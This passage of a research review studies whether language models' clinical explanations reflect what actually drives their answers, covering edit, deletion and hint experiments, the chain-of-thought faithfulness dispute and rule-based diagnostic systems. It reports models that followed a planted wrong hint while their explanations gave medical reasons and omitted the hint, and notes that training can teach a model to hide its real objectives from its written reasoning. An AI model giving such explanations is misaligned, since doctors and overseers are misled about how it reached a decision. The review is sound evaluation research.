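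Keeping the same answer after an edit was usually reasonable. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions, and for 98.5% of them neither thought that the correct answer had clearly changed. The figure therefore depends on whether the *reasoning* should have mentioned the edit. In the mountain sickness example it clearly should have, since the text is about a condition that the question no longer names. This is less clear for other edits, and probably more than half of them changed only the patient's age or sex, judging by how often each kind of edit could be applied. The rule for ages would change the 34-year-old librarian's age to 5, 12, 75 or 85. At 75 she would still have the same five symptoms, and a faithful explanation could reasonably leave out her age. An age of 5 would be implausible for a librarian, and the clinicians did find many of the edited questions odd. One rated 55% of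 them fully valid and the other 37%.

The measurement seems sound. Xu and colleagues first searched the reasoning for the new word. When they then had a language model judge whether the reasoning used the new information, the figure rose only slightly, to 74.3%. It ranged from 26% to 96% across models. BioMistral had one of the two highest figures, but its explanations averaged about 21 words, which left little room to mention anything. The researchers didn't save the reasoning of the three closed models, so the figure does not cover GPT-4o or Claude.

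The 16.6% may be more worrying than the 72.9%, because in those cases the answer changed after the edit but the reasoning did not mention what had changed. Some of this is instability, since most of the open models also changed 17% to 34% of their answers when an irrelevant sentence, such as one about a cousin's travels, was added to the question. But a doctor who read only the explanation couldn't tell an unstable answer from a reasoned one.

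### Removing the evidence that a model cites

The other two medical studies asked models which facts they had relied on and then removed those facts from the question. Afolabi and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model gave up to five reasons, each with a phrase quoted from the question. The researchers replaced one quoted phrase at a time with the word "redacted" and asked the question again. Only 10% to 12% of the replacements changed the answer, depending on the model.

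One of their cases is a baby boy with silver hair, repeated bacterial infections and unusual white blood cells, which together point to a rare immune disorder, Chediak-Higashi syndrome. One of the cited reasons is "recurrent bacterial infections". When that phrase is redacted, the model still gets the same information from the next sentence, which mentions that he has been in hospital several times for bacterial infections.

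Afolabi and colleagues also found that redactions were more likely to turn a wrong answer into a right one than the reverse. When a model had first got a question wrong, 14% to 31% of redactions produced the right answer, whereas 5% to 11% produced a wrong answer when it had first got the question right. They read this as likely evidence of unfaithfulness, though not proof. However, each model got only 8 to 14 questions wrong, and for Claude and Gemini the difference could be chance. A model's confidence may also be lower on the questions it gets wrong, in which case almost any disturbance could change its answers.

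Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test with 150 MedQA questions and six other models, including GPT-4o-mini and MedGemma 27B. Each model named five clinical concepts as the basis for its answer, and the researchers deleted each concept from the question in turn. The answer changed after 23.3% of the deletions. Deleting symptoms changed it least often (19%), and deleting anatomical findings most often (32%).

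The figure was 21% when the model's original answer was right and 40% when it was wrong. Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often get the right answer by a shortcut and justify it afterwards. They also asked each question ten times and found that the more consistent a model's answers were, the fewer of its cited concepts were necessary.

The study contains a useful check on this reading, because the researchers also had each question reworded without changing the facts:

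| Model | Answers that changed when a cited concept was deleted (%) | Answers that changed when the question was reworded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33 | 14 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25 | 16 |
| MedGemma 27B | 23 | 10 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 28 | 30 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13 | 14 |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 28 | 51 |

For three of the six models, rewording the question changed the answer at least as often as deleting a concept did. The comparison isn't exact, because rewording alters the whole text and a deletion only part of it. Still, the study may count some concepts as necessary only because the model's answer was unstable and other edits could have changed it too. This would also explain the gap between right and wrong answers, if answers are less stable on the questions models get wrong.

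The paper's worked example raises the same doubt. In it, a newborn has a cleft palate and a heart defect, and GPT-4o-mini cites DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, as one of its five concepts. The researchers counted this concept as necessary because deleting it changed the answer. But the printed case doesn't mention DiGeorge syndrome, so it is unclear what they deleted. One of the three rewordings of this question also changed the model's answer.

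### A perfect rule-follower can fail a removal test

Instability makes cited facts look more important than they are. Surplus evidence has the opposite effect, which is easy to see with threshold rules. The argument below is based on the DSM-5 rule, not on an experiment.

A patient with seven symptoms of depression, including both core ones (depressed mood and loss of interest), still meets the criteria if any one is removed. Suppose a model applies the criteria perfectly and lists all seven symptoms in its explanation. When a researcher deletes one symptom at a time, the model correctly keeps the diagnosis every time and scores 0 out of 7, even though it counted every symptom. The librarian has only five symptoms, so the same model withholds the diagnosis after each deletion and scores 5 out of 5.

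The model that guesses from the word "tearful" also gets a score. It cites tearfulness as evidence of depressed mood, so its answer changes only when the researcher deletes that item:

| Patient's symptoms | Model that counts | Model that guesses from "tearful" |
|---|---|---|
| Five, with depressed mood as the only core symptom | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Six, with depressed mood as the only core symptom | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
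| Seven, including both core symptoms | 0 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

The test works very well for the librarian. With six symptoms, it can't distinguish the two models, because both change their answer only when depressed mood is removed. With seven, the guessing model gets the better score.

A model that followed the diagnostic rule perfectly would still not score close to 100% on a realistic mix of patients. It would average about 50% if all 227 qualifying combinations of symptoms were equally common, and less if more of the patients had more symptoms than the minimum.

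Most MedQA questions don't involve a threshold rule, but many contain more clues than a reader needs. The baby's silver hair and unusual blood cells may well be enough for the diagnosis without the infections. Easy questions probably have more of these spare clues, and models get easy questions right more often. So even a model that used all the evidence it cited would be expected to score low on correct answers. Bolla and colleagues found lower scores on easier questions. MiniMax scored 4% on the easy ones and 38% on the hard ones, though only 23 questions counted as hard. Spare clues could explain this pattern, but so could shortcuts or wavering, and the study can't distinguish between them.

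Both teams acknowledge part of the problem. Bolla and colleagues list redundant clues among their limitations, and Afolabi and colleagues describe their figure as a lower bound because it ignores combinations of reasons. Deleting facts in groups would help only if the groups were the right ones. For the patient with seven symptoms, only one of the 21 possible pairs (the two core symptoms) should reverse the diagnosis when deleted, while deleting any three symptoms should reverse it. A fairer test would use the rule to identify the pivotal conditions, the smallest set of facts whose change should reverse the decision.

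Deletion has another weakness with checklists. If a note doesn't mention sleep, a model might still infer insomnia from the patient's exhaustion. Replacing "woken at four" with "sleeps soundly" would leave much less room for that inference.

### Planting a hint

Hints avoid the problem of surplus evidence, because the researcher knows what changed the answer. In one of Turpin and colleagues' experiments, as Barez and colleagues describe it, the prompt always put the correct option in the same position, for example B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by up to 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and justified whichever answer the model had picked.

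Afolabi and colleagues tried the same trick on their newer models, and it no longer worked. When the examples all had B as the answer, the models wrongly chose B in only 1% or 2% of the test questions. A blunter cue worked extremely well. The researchers added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B", naming a wrong option:

| Model | Correct without a hint (%) | Correct with a wrong hint (%) | Chose the hinted answer (%) | Explanations that mentioned using the hint (%) |
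|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91 | 26 | 74 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89 | 20 | 80 | 51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87 | 13 | 85 | 0 |

GPT-5 and Gemini gave medical reasons for the wrong answer and did not mention the hint that had prompted it. Claude mentioned the hint about half the time, but followed it just as often in those cases (80%) as in the others.

The zeros may be slightly too low, because the researchers used a text search that depended on the word "hint" and would have missed an explanation like "the question already gives the answer as B". The models also had only two to four sentences for their reasoning. But models that reason at length also often left the hint out when Anthropic ran a similar test, modelled on Turpin and colleagues'. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

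This is the clearest evidence in the three medical studies that an explanation can leave out the main cause of an answer. It doesn't show how often that happens in ordinary use, where nobody states the answer in the prompt, but medical records often contain weaker hints. A referral letter may suggest a diagnosis, an old discharge summary may repeat one, and a medication list may include an antidepressant. A model could follow any of these and then justify the diagnosis with a list of criteria. A simple test would be to add the family doctor's opinion to a version of the librarian's note in which the symptoms last only five days, and check whether the diagnosis and the checklist change.

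### The dispute over chains of thought

Barez and colleagues conclude from results like these that a chain of thought needs further checks before it can be accepted as an explanation. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that an explanation that leaves out a hint is incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful. A model runs many processes at once, so any short account of its computation has to leave things out.

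They tested this on general-knowledge questions, mostly with three small open models. The hint was a line saying that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, or a less obvious cue such as a mark beside one of the options. In at least 80% of the cases where the hint changed the answer, the reasoning did not mention it. Zaman and Srivastava then asked whether this reasoning had nonetheless helped to change the answer. They separated two effects on the probability of the hinted answer:

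- The direct effect is the change from adding the hint to the question while keeping the original reasoning.
- The indirect effect is the change from keeping the original question but swapping in the reasoning that the model wrote after seeing the hint.

Suppose the hinted answer initially has a probability of 10%. Adding only the hint raises it to 30%, and swapping in only the new reasoning raises it to 45%. The direct effect is then 20 points and the indirect effect is 35. If the reasoning had no effect on the answer, the indirect effect would be zero. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was reliably different from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. Llama 3.3 70B showed the same pattern, while Qwen3 32B, a reasoning model, gave more mixed results.

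So the hint can affect the answer through reasoning that never mentions it, which is an objection to calling all such reasoning an afterthought. But the effect may be partly trivial, because if the swapped-in text names an answer, the model is likely to repeat it, regardless of how the model first reached that answer.

Zaman and Srivastava also argue that models would mention hints more often if they had more chances to. They drew many explanations for each question and estimated the probability that at least one of *k* would mention the hint. With the professor's hint, this probability reached almost 90% for one model at *k* = 16 but stayed below 50% for the other two. It has to rise with *k* unless the model never mentions the hint. If 10% of explanations mention it, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. But a doctor normally reads only one explanation, which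 in this example would omit the hint 90% of the time.

They reply that luck would raise the figure similarly for every type of hint, whereas it stayed nearly flat for the subtler ones. But luck could also produce this pattern if the types of hint had different starting rates. At a starting rate of 0.1%, the figure would still be below 2% after 16 attempts.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all chains of thought are faithful, and they recommend testing them in several ways. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem and that written steps may be necessary for hard tasks. They also accept that a textbook justification can help a doctor check a diagnosis the model reached by recalling similar cases. But they worry that the doctor will trust the justification too much, and that it will hide errors that only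 the real process would reveal.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether an explanation must name every important cause. Suppose the family doctor's opinion leads a model to write that five days of symptoms are long enough, and this statement leads it to diagnose depression, but the explanation never mentions the opinion. For Zaman and Srivastava, the explanation could be faithful but incomplete. Barez and colleagues make completeness a condition of faithfulness, so they would consider it unfaithful. A psychiatrist reading it could spot the wrong duration but would not learn that the family doctor's opinion had influenced the model. If the opinion had instead changed the model's judgement of whether the patient's distress was clinically significant, the psychiatrist might find no error in the explanation.

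Human doctors rationalise too, but Barez and colleagues give three reasons to hold models to a higher standard. People in critical jobs face cross-examination against documents and other evidence, a check that readers of a chain of thought often skip. Training can also teach a model to keep its real objectives out of its written reasoning. Finally, researchers may inspect a model's internal workings in ways that would be unacceptable with a person.

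None of the three medical studies included the leading models of late 2026, and the earlier trends conflict. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models relied less on their written reasoning on most tasks. But in a comparison that Barez and colleagues cite, DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, mentioned hints 59% of the time, against 7% for the ordinary DeepSeek-V3. The rates for GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1 are therefore a poor guide to how often their successors would leave out a hint.

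## Experiments that reverse the criteria a model says decided the case

Deleting one fact at a time is a poor test of an explanation when the patient has more symptoms than the diagnosis requires. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), a study of systems that match patients to clinical trials, instead changes all the conditions that a model presents as decisive and checks whether the model's decision reverses.

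### What the criteria predict

Suppose the librarian has also stopped enjoying her choir and lost her appetite. She now has seven of the nine symptoms, including both core ones. To reverse the diagnosis by removing symptoms, a researcher would have to remove either both core symptoms or any three of the seven.

Other parts of the rule can each reverse the diagnosis on their own. For example, the diagnosis no longer holds if the symptoms have lasted only five days, cause no significant distress or impairment, or come from a drug. The smallest pivotal set for the whole rule is therefore a single fact, and several facts each form such a set.

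The criteria predict what each edit to her note should do, and the predictions differ from those for a model that guesses from the word "tearful":

| Change to the note | What remains | Diagnosis under DSM-5 | Diagnosis by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insomnia | Six symptoms, both core | Stays | Stays |
| No depressed mood or tearfulness | Six symptoms, one core | Stays | Goes |
| No depressed mood, tearfulness or loss of interest | Five symptoms, none core | Goes | Goes |
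| No insomnia, fatigue or worthlessness | Four symptoms, both core | Goes | Stays |
| Symptoms for only five days | Seven symptoms, both core | Goes | Stays |

Removing both core symptoms is the smallest change to her symptoms that should reverse the diagnosis, but it is a poor test because both models withdraw the diagnosis. Shortening the duration distinguishes the models, as does removing only depressed mood, which should not change the diagnosis.

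The trial-matching study turns the idea into a score. Let *d* be a model's decision about a patient and δ the conditions that its explanation presents as decisive. Someone edits the record as little as possible so that δ no longer holds, and the same model makes a new decision, *d′*. Over all the validly edited records:

flip rate = number of records where *d′* ≠ *d* / number of edited records

If a model names duration as decisive for ten patients and reverses six of those decisions when the duration changes, its flip rate is 60%. The test does not require the correct diagnosis, because it compares the model's decisions only with its own explanations. The flip rate therefore measures faithfulness, not whether the model applies the diagnostic criteria correctly. A model that wrongly took four symptoms to be enough could still score 100% if it named the conditions its own rule depended on.

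### Trial matchers that rejected a patient

A clinical trial has inclusion criteria, all of which a patient must meet, and exclusion criteria, any of which rules the patient out. The researchers tested several "matchers", meaning a language model with a prompt that makes it decide whether a patient is eligible. They took the patients each matcher had rejected and went through five steps:

1. Collect the reasons for the rejection from the matcher's output.
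2. Have a language model make the smallest edits to the patient's record that remove all of those reasons.
3. Have another language model check that the edits worked, left other relevant facts alone, created no new grounds for rejection and made medical sense. Discard the record if they didn't.
4. Run the same matcher on the edited record.
5. Count a flip if the matcher now accepts the patient.

One of the study's sample patients is a 10-year-old boy who snores, stops breathing at night and falls asleep in class. A matcher called LLMMatch rejected him from a sleep apnea trial on the grounds that he was a child and the trial didn't list children as eligible. The test would change his age to an adult's and check whether LLMMatch then accepted him.

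GPT-5 edited and checked the records for these results. The right-hand column shows each rate corrected using a clinician's review of a sample of the edits.

| Matcher | Model | Flip rate (%) | Corrected flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | GPT-4.1 | 65.0 | 72.7 |
| TrialGPT | GPT-4.1 | 61.1 | 55.3 |
| Chain of thought | GPT-5 | 59.5 | 67.3 |
| LLMMatch, told to list what would have to change | GPT-4.1 | 57.7 | 55.8 |
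| LLMMatch | GPT-4.1 | 48.9 | 51.4 |
| ZSPM | GPT-4.1 | 26.6 | 24.1 |

Even the best matcher rejected about a third of the patients after the edits had addressed every reason it gave. Telling LLMMatch to list the changes that would make the patient eligible raised its rate by nine points, but the clinician's correction reduced that gain to about four points, well within the margin of error. Asking a model for pivotal conditions evidently doesn't ensure that it names the right ones.

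TrialGPT is the closest of these matchers to a diagnostic checklist. It labels each criterion separately and gives a reason for each label, and a fixed rule then accepts the patient unless a label counts against them. Because the labels determine the decision, TrialGPT must have marked at least one criterion as failing whenever it rejected an edited record. This may have been the criterion it originally marked as failing or a different one. A matcher's last step can therefore be perfectly faithful even if its reasons don't predict what it will decide for a slightly different patient.

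ZSPM also judges each criterion, but the way it was tested may partly explain its low score. The researchers edited only the facts that ZSPM labeled as contradicting a criterion and did not fill in information missing from the record. If ZSPM had rejected a patient partly because information was missing, that reason would have remained after the edit.

When a decision doesn't flip, the stated reason may have had no influence, or it may have had some influence alongside another reason that the matcher left out. Barez and colleagues would call the explanation unfaithful in both cases, while Zaman and Srivastava would call it incomplete in the second. Flips are also ambiguous because the study reports no comparison with irrelevant edits, so some matchers may have changed their decisions merely because the record had been reworded.

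### How far the flip rates can be trusted

The clinician reviewed 118 of the edited records and judged 93 valid, or about 80%. Among the records where the decision hadn't changed, the most common fault was that the edit hadn't removed the stated reason. A matcher was then right to reject the patient again, which is why the correction raises the rates for the chain-of-thought matchers. The corrected figures are rough, because the correction is based on one clinician's review of 16 to 18 records for each matcher in the table.

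The results also depend on the quality of the editing. LLMMatch flipped on 39% of the records when GPT-4.1 did the editing and checking, and on 49% when GPT-5 did both. VERDICT, the study's own system, uses a solver to derive the decision from the stated conditions, but it flipped on only 84.3% because a language model can misread an edited record. The matchers' scores look less bad compared with 84.3% than with 100%.

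Other limits affect how far the results apply to diagnosis. Trial eligibility usually requires a patient to pass every criterion, whereas a "five of nine" rule lets patients miss different combinations of criteria and still qualify. The patients were synthetic, with short and tidy records. The researchers also tested only changes from ineligible to eligible, which for depression would mean giving a fifth symptom to a patient with four. They did not test the opposite change, which would correspond to taking a symptom away from the librarian or shortening her illness.

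### Withdrawing a conclusion

In *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested both directions using drug-safety rules. They chose the deciding fact themselves instead of taking it from the model's explanation. One rule is to reduce the dose of the painkiller tramadol in older adults whose creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, is below 30 mL/min. The patient's details triggered the rule in some questions but not in others.

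The 28 models averaged 57.7% on questions where the rule applied and 37.1% on questions where it didn't. All but three did worse on the second kind, which required them to withdraw a warning. The best model overall, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was one of the three exceptions, scoring 74.6% and 77.9%, but it answered both questions correctly in only 48.3% of the linked pairs.

Each model wrote a brief rationale before its answer. Of the responses that wrongly answered questions where the rule no longer applied, 85.6% mentioned the changed fact, yet 69.8% kept the same choice of drug. Xu and colleagues reported a different failure, in which most of the reasoning didn't mention the edit. A reader who checked only whether the explanation mentioned the patient's kidney function would usually have accepted these wrong answers.

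In one case, a 73-year-old man has a clearance of 52, so the tramadol rule doesn't apply. Lingshu-32B, a medical model, noted the figure and correctly concluded that none of the listed painkillers needed a lower dose. It then wrote that moderate kidney impairment calls for less tramadol, and chose tramadol. The explanation contradicts itself, but its last step may accurately describe the wrong rule the model ended up using.

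Hou and colleagues suspect that models hold on to familiar associations between drugs and risks. But part of the gap may arise because the right answer is often "None of the above" when a warning no longer applies, and a model might avoid that answer whatever the rule. Models may also withdraw a diagnosis more readily than a safety warning, since caution about drugs is seldom penalised. Still, Shen and colleagues found a similar weakness when the prompt included clinical guidelines. When an edit should have changed the recommendation, their best model gave the correct new one in 61 of 100 cases.

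### Asking the model to make the change

Having a model edit the case is another way to test whether it knows what its answer depends on. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) gave six models 150 MedQA exam questions. After a model answered a question, they gave it one of the other options as a target. The model had to rewrite the question with the smallest realistic change to the case that would make the target correct, then answer the new version. They counted an attempt as valid if the change was small and plausible and the new answer matched the target.

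MedGemma 27B succeeded on a question about the blood thinner heparin. The patient weighed 50 kg, so the correct loading dose was 60 × 50 × 0.5 = 1,500 units. The model changed the weight to 100 kg to make 3,000 units correct. GPT-4o-mini did worse on a question about a young man whose bowel disease implied a particular biopsy finding. It changed the patient's sex to female to make a different finding correct, but its answer stayed the same.

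Only 228 of the 900 attempts (25.3%) were valid. In 57% of the failures, the change didn't move the answer. In 26% it altered too much of the case, and in 15% the model restated the target answer instead of changing a clinical fact. Accuracy on the original questions was a poor guide to success:

| Model | Correct answers (%) | Valid edits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 87 | 63 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 83 | 25 |
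| DeepSeek R1 (32B version) | 82 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79 | 25 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 72 | 11 |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 55 | 18 |

DeepSeek's score suggests that a model can often pick the right answer without being able to describe what would make another answer right. But the task is harder than naming pivotal conditions. The target was the first option that differed from the model's answer, and for some questions no small change could make that option correct. When the answer stayed the same, the model may have made a useless edit, or made a good one and failed to respond to it. Language models did all the judging, and no clinician checked their judgments.

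The models also ranked differently in the same team's experiment that deleted the concepts a model had cited. DeepSeek's answers were the most sensitive to those deletions, but it was the worst at constructing a change, while MedGemma was the best at constructing one even though its answers were among the least sensitive. The two experiments probably measure different abilities, though a comparison of six models proves little.

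### Rules for missing information

Medical records don't mention many criteria, and a decision may depend on how a model treats the missing information. One sample patient in the trial-matching study is a man with sudden breathlessness and chest pain after a hip replacement. The trial requires a scan confirming a clot in the lung, and his record doesn't mention one. ZSPM rejected him, but in the reference answer he is eligible and would have such checks at the screening visit. Either choice could be sensible, so a hospital might want to set a rule.

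*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* tests whether matchers follow such rules. The researchers wrote a set of them, worked out the decision that they required for each patient, and gave the matchers increasing amounts of help. These are the percentages of decisions that agreed with the rules:

| Matcher and model | No rules given | Rules in the prompt | Rules and verified facts | Each gap filled in by the rules |
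|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMMatch, GPT-5-mini | 67.5 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 71.9 |
| LLMMatch, GPT-5 | 70.2 | 67.9 | 69.9 | 71.4 |
| ZSPM, GPT-5-mini | 66.3 | 67.3 | 71.9 | 80.1 |
| ZSPM, GPT-5 | 62.8 | 66.3 | 69.4 | 81.1 |

Putting the rules in the prompt hardly helped, and it slightly lowered LLMMatch's agreement. Misreading the record may explain some of the mismatches in the first two columns. It is a much weaker explanation for the right-hand column, where the matcher received the facts and a value for every gap and only had to combine them. It still departed from the required decision in 19% to 29% of cases. In those cases, an explanation that listed every value correctly would look well grounded but wouldn't account for the decision.

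Lin's depression raters flagged fewer people when told to treat unmentioned symptoms as absent, but this overall drop doesn't show that a model followed the rule for any particular person.

### Changing the criteria themselves

All of these experiments change the patient or the help the model gets. An experiment could instead keep the patient the same and change the criteria, for example by raising the threshold for depression from five symptoms to six. The model should then change its diagnosis if it relies on the supplied criteria rather than on what it remembers of DSM-5. No published experiment appears to do this with diagnostic criteria. The closest ones use revised guidelines and altered evidence about treatments.

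In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,709 real revisions to guideline recommendations, including 177 changes to diagnosis and 116 changes to a threshold. They gave each of 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline. GPT-5 then judged whether the model's response recognised the change and whether it included everything that had changed.

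The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of the revisions but fully incorporated only 77.9%. For the small model Qwen3-4B, the figures were 90.8% and 58.5%. Memory of the old rule seems to explain little of this gap, because only 5.9% of Qwen's responses kept outdated content. Responses often left out parts of the revision, including qualifiers that limit when a recommendation applies. An instruction to prioritise the new evidence reduced outdated content to 4.3% but left full incorporation almost unchanged. Two clinicians who reviewed 300 responses found a similar gap. However, the models only had to state the updated recommendation, not apply it to a patient.

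Models may follow supplied text even when it is absurd. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took reports of real clinical trials and replaced the treatment with a made-up word, an unrelated drug, an everyday object or a poison. They then asked nine models whether the treatment worked better than the alternative. The models mostly answered as the original evidence implied, even when the treatment was a bowling ball or mustard gas. One model reasoned that a SIM card might be some kind of flat, absorbable material. A prompt that encouraged scepticism made the models choose "uncertain" only a little more often.

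The questions asked what "these studies" showed, so following the text was partly the correct response. The task was also easier than applying a changed threshold. Swapping a drug for a bowling ball leaves the comparison of results unchanged, while a new threshold changes what the model has to do with the patient's symptoms. Models have trouble with thresholds even when nobody has altered the criteria. Kim and Wang found that a language model's program for ICD-11 mood disorders used a threshold that didn't match the manual.

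A method from outside medicine could fill the gap. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026), a study of models that sort texts into categories, reassigns the definitions among the category names. A model that follows the definitions then gives different answers from one that relies on what the names usually mean.

A researcher could keep the librarian's original five symptoms but supply criteria that require six. Attaching the criteria to an invented disorder would be best, since a model might reasonably refuse to apply a false version of DSM-5. A second prompt could attach the same criteria to the name "major depressive episode", to test how much the familiar name matters. If the model made the diagnosis only under the familiar name, the researcher could check whether its explanation gives the usual threshold of five, or cites the new threshold and reports a sixth symptom that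 isn't in the librarian's note.

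## Systems in which a program applies the criteria

If diagnostic criteria are changed to require six symptoms instead of five, a language model given the new criteria may still apply the five-symptom rule from its training data. In a program, changing the 5 to a 6 is enough to ensure that a patient with five symptoms no longer qualifies. Several systems therefore use a language model to read the record and a program to make the decision. The program's part of the explanation is faithful by construction, because it is a log of the steps that produced the decision.

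### The depression rule as a formula

The rule for a major depressive episode fits on one line:

episode = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₉ ≥ 5) ∧ (s₁ ∨ s₂) ∧ (days ≥ 14) ∧ harm ∧ ¬cause

Each s is 1 if the patient has that symptom in the form the manual requires and 0 if not. The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not". "Harm" stands for significant distress or impairment, and "cause" for a drug or medical condition that explains the episode. A language model would read the librarian's note and fill in twelve values:

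| Item | Value | Evidence in the note |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ depressed mood | 1 | low most of the day, nearly every day |
| s₂ loss of interest | 0 | still enjoys her choir |
| s₃ weight or appetite | 0 | both steady |
| s₄ sleep | 1 | wakes at four |
| s₅ agitation or slowing | 0 | none visible |
| s₆ fatigue | 1 | exhausted |
| s₇ worthlessness or guilt | 1 | feels worthless |
| s₈ concentration | 1 | can't follow a page of print |
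| s₉ thoughts of death | 0 | none |
| days | 21 | three weeks |
| harm | true | missed six days of work |
| cause | false | no alcohol or drugs, normal thyroid tests |

The program then does the rest and records each step:

1. 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 5, and 5 ≥ 5: true
2. s₁ or s₂ is 1: true
3. 21 ≥ 14: true
4. harm: true
5. no other cause: true
6. episode: true

The note can affect the diagnosis only through the twelve values. If her symptoms had lasted five days, step 3 would fail and the program would not give the diagnosis, however tearful she was. Yuan and colleagues' DSM-5 graph does not guarantee this limit, because a language model still makes the diagnosis and the graph is used to check the claims in an explanation.

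A model that guesses depression from the word "tearful" could still fill in the table to suit its guess. But it would have to enter a wrong value to change the outcome, and a doctor can check each value against the note. The doctor would easily notice 21 days entered for a five-day illness, but would find it much harder to dispute "true" for harm when a patient has missed one day of work, because the manual doesn't define how much impairment is significant.

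### Rules that a model drafts and an expert corrects

Kim and Wang use the language model only to translate the manual into Datalog, a language for writing logical rules, and an expert corrects the result. The model receives no information about the patient. A solver then applies the rules to facts that are already coded, such as "depressed mood, 5.7 weeks" or "one past depressive episode". They intend the method for both DSM-5-TR and ICD-11 but tested it only on four ICD-11 mood disorders, with 30 hypothetical patients. They did not test whether a person or a machine could reliably extract those facts from a real record.

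They also asked the same models to diagnose the patients directly. These are the numbers of correct diagnoses out of 30:

| Model | Direct diagnosis | Uncorrected program |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22 | 22 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 19 | 8, and 4 partly correct |
| Llama 3.2 | 19 | 9 |

The uncorrected programs were no better than the models themselves, and two of the three were much worse. GPT-4o's program had a circular dependency between mixed episodes and manic and depressive episodes. Its final rules also checked only for past episodes, because the manual's wording is "history of", so a patient in a first mixed episode got no diagnosis. Gemini's program ignored the patient's history, possibly because the only worked example in the prompt was for schizophrenia, whose rule doesn't use history. Llama's program counted symptoms without separating the core ones, used a threshold that isn't in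 the manual, and diagnosed bipolar I disorder in 25 of the 30 patients.

Llama's program contains a wrong threshold, which an accurate trace would report every time. That explanation would be faithful but useless to the patient, though an expert who finds the error can fix it once for everyone. Correcting GPT-4o's 107-line program required adding 57 lines and removing 10, and most of that work required clinical knowledge. The corrected program got all 30 diagnoses right. But the reference diagnoses came from a program that Kim and Wang had written by hand and checked against the manual, so the perfect score mainly means that their two programs agree.

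Even then, the program can omit a relevant diagnosis, as one of the 30 cases shows. The patient has had delusions, disorganised behaviour and passivity experiences (the sense that an outside force controls one's thoughts or actions) for about four weeks, and had one depressive episode in the past. The corrected program diagnoses single-episode depressive disorder, which is scored as correct. All three models, when asked directly, found no mood disorder and were marked wrong. A psychiatrist would surely want to consider schizophrenia first, but the program has no rule for it. Every step in the program's trace would be correct, and the trace would not show that schizophrenia was never considered.

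In *CodeClinic*, Ossowski, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to replace most expert correction, which is slow, with tests. A language model turns intensive care guidelines into small functions, and a second model tests each function on about 100 cases with known answers. The system accepts functions that get more than 90% of the cases right. With the finished library of functions, a small model answered 45.3% of questions about patients' records correctly, compared with 38.1% without it. But a function can pass while being wrong about one patient in twelve, and it will be wrong about similar patients every time. Ossowski and colleagues warn that such errors could spread unnoticed into systems that use the library.

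### The same facts, decided by a model or by rules

*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison by giving a model and a program the same facts. It covers lung cancer treatment, which isn't diagnosis but does follow explicit criteria. In its system, MedDEx, a language model extracts facts such as tumour size, affected lymph nodes and mutations. A program calculates the cancer's stage and uses it to pick one of nine treatment scenarios, such as "postoperative adjuvant" for a patient who has already had surgery to remove the tumour. The model then writes a plan within that scenario. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 drafted the rules, and the researchers reviewed them. The models that read the records were much smaller, with seven or eight billion parameters.

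In the comparison, the program and the model both received the patient's facts and the correct stage, and only had to choose the scenario:

| Who chose the scenario | Agreement with the clinician's plan (%) |
|---|---|
| Model, with a list of the scenarios | 38.3 |
| Model, with the guideline's rules for each scenario | 59.5 |
| The same, plus chain of thought | 58.3 |
| The same, plus nine worked examples | 35.4 |
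| Program | 79.9 |

Writing out its reasoning helped the model identify the right broad group of scenarios, but it didn't help the model apply the rules. With written reasoning, the model identified the right group as often as the program did (94.2%), so the remaining errors were in the finer distinctions. A larger model might well close some of the gap with the program.

The program loses its advantage when its inputs are poor. With the same rules, agreement was 67.0% when the program used facts and stages produced by MedDEx, but 24.7% when it used a free-text summary of the patient and the model's guess at the stage.

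MedDEx also scored 96.3% for correct conclusions on the 7,458 guideline cases that Chen and colleagues built, against 83.7% for the best system in which a model applied the guideline. Lu and colleagues compiled their rules from the decision trees behind those cases, so the 96.3% mostly measures how often a small model read a tidy case correctly.

The result most relevant to explanations is a small one from Lu and colleagues, who kept the program's cancer stage and paired it with either the rules that had set each part of the stage or the model's own account. A language model judged the quality of the reasoning and gave the rules 70.8 out of 100 and the model's account 46.5, so the faithful explanation also scored better. Yet the complete stage was right for only 26.9% of patients, so a doctor reading the rules would usually have seen a true account of how the program reached a wrong stage.

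### VERDICT

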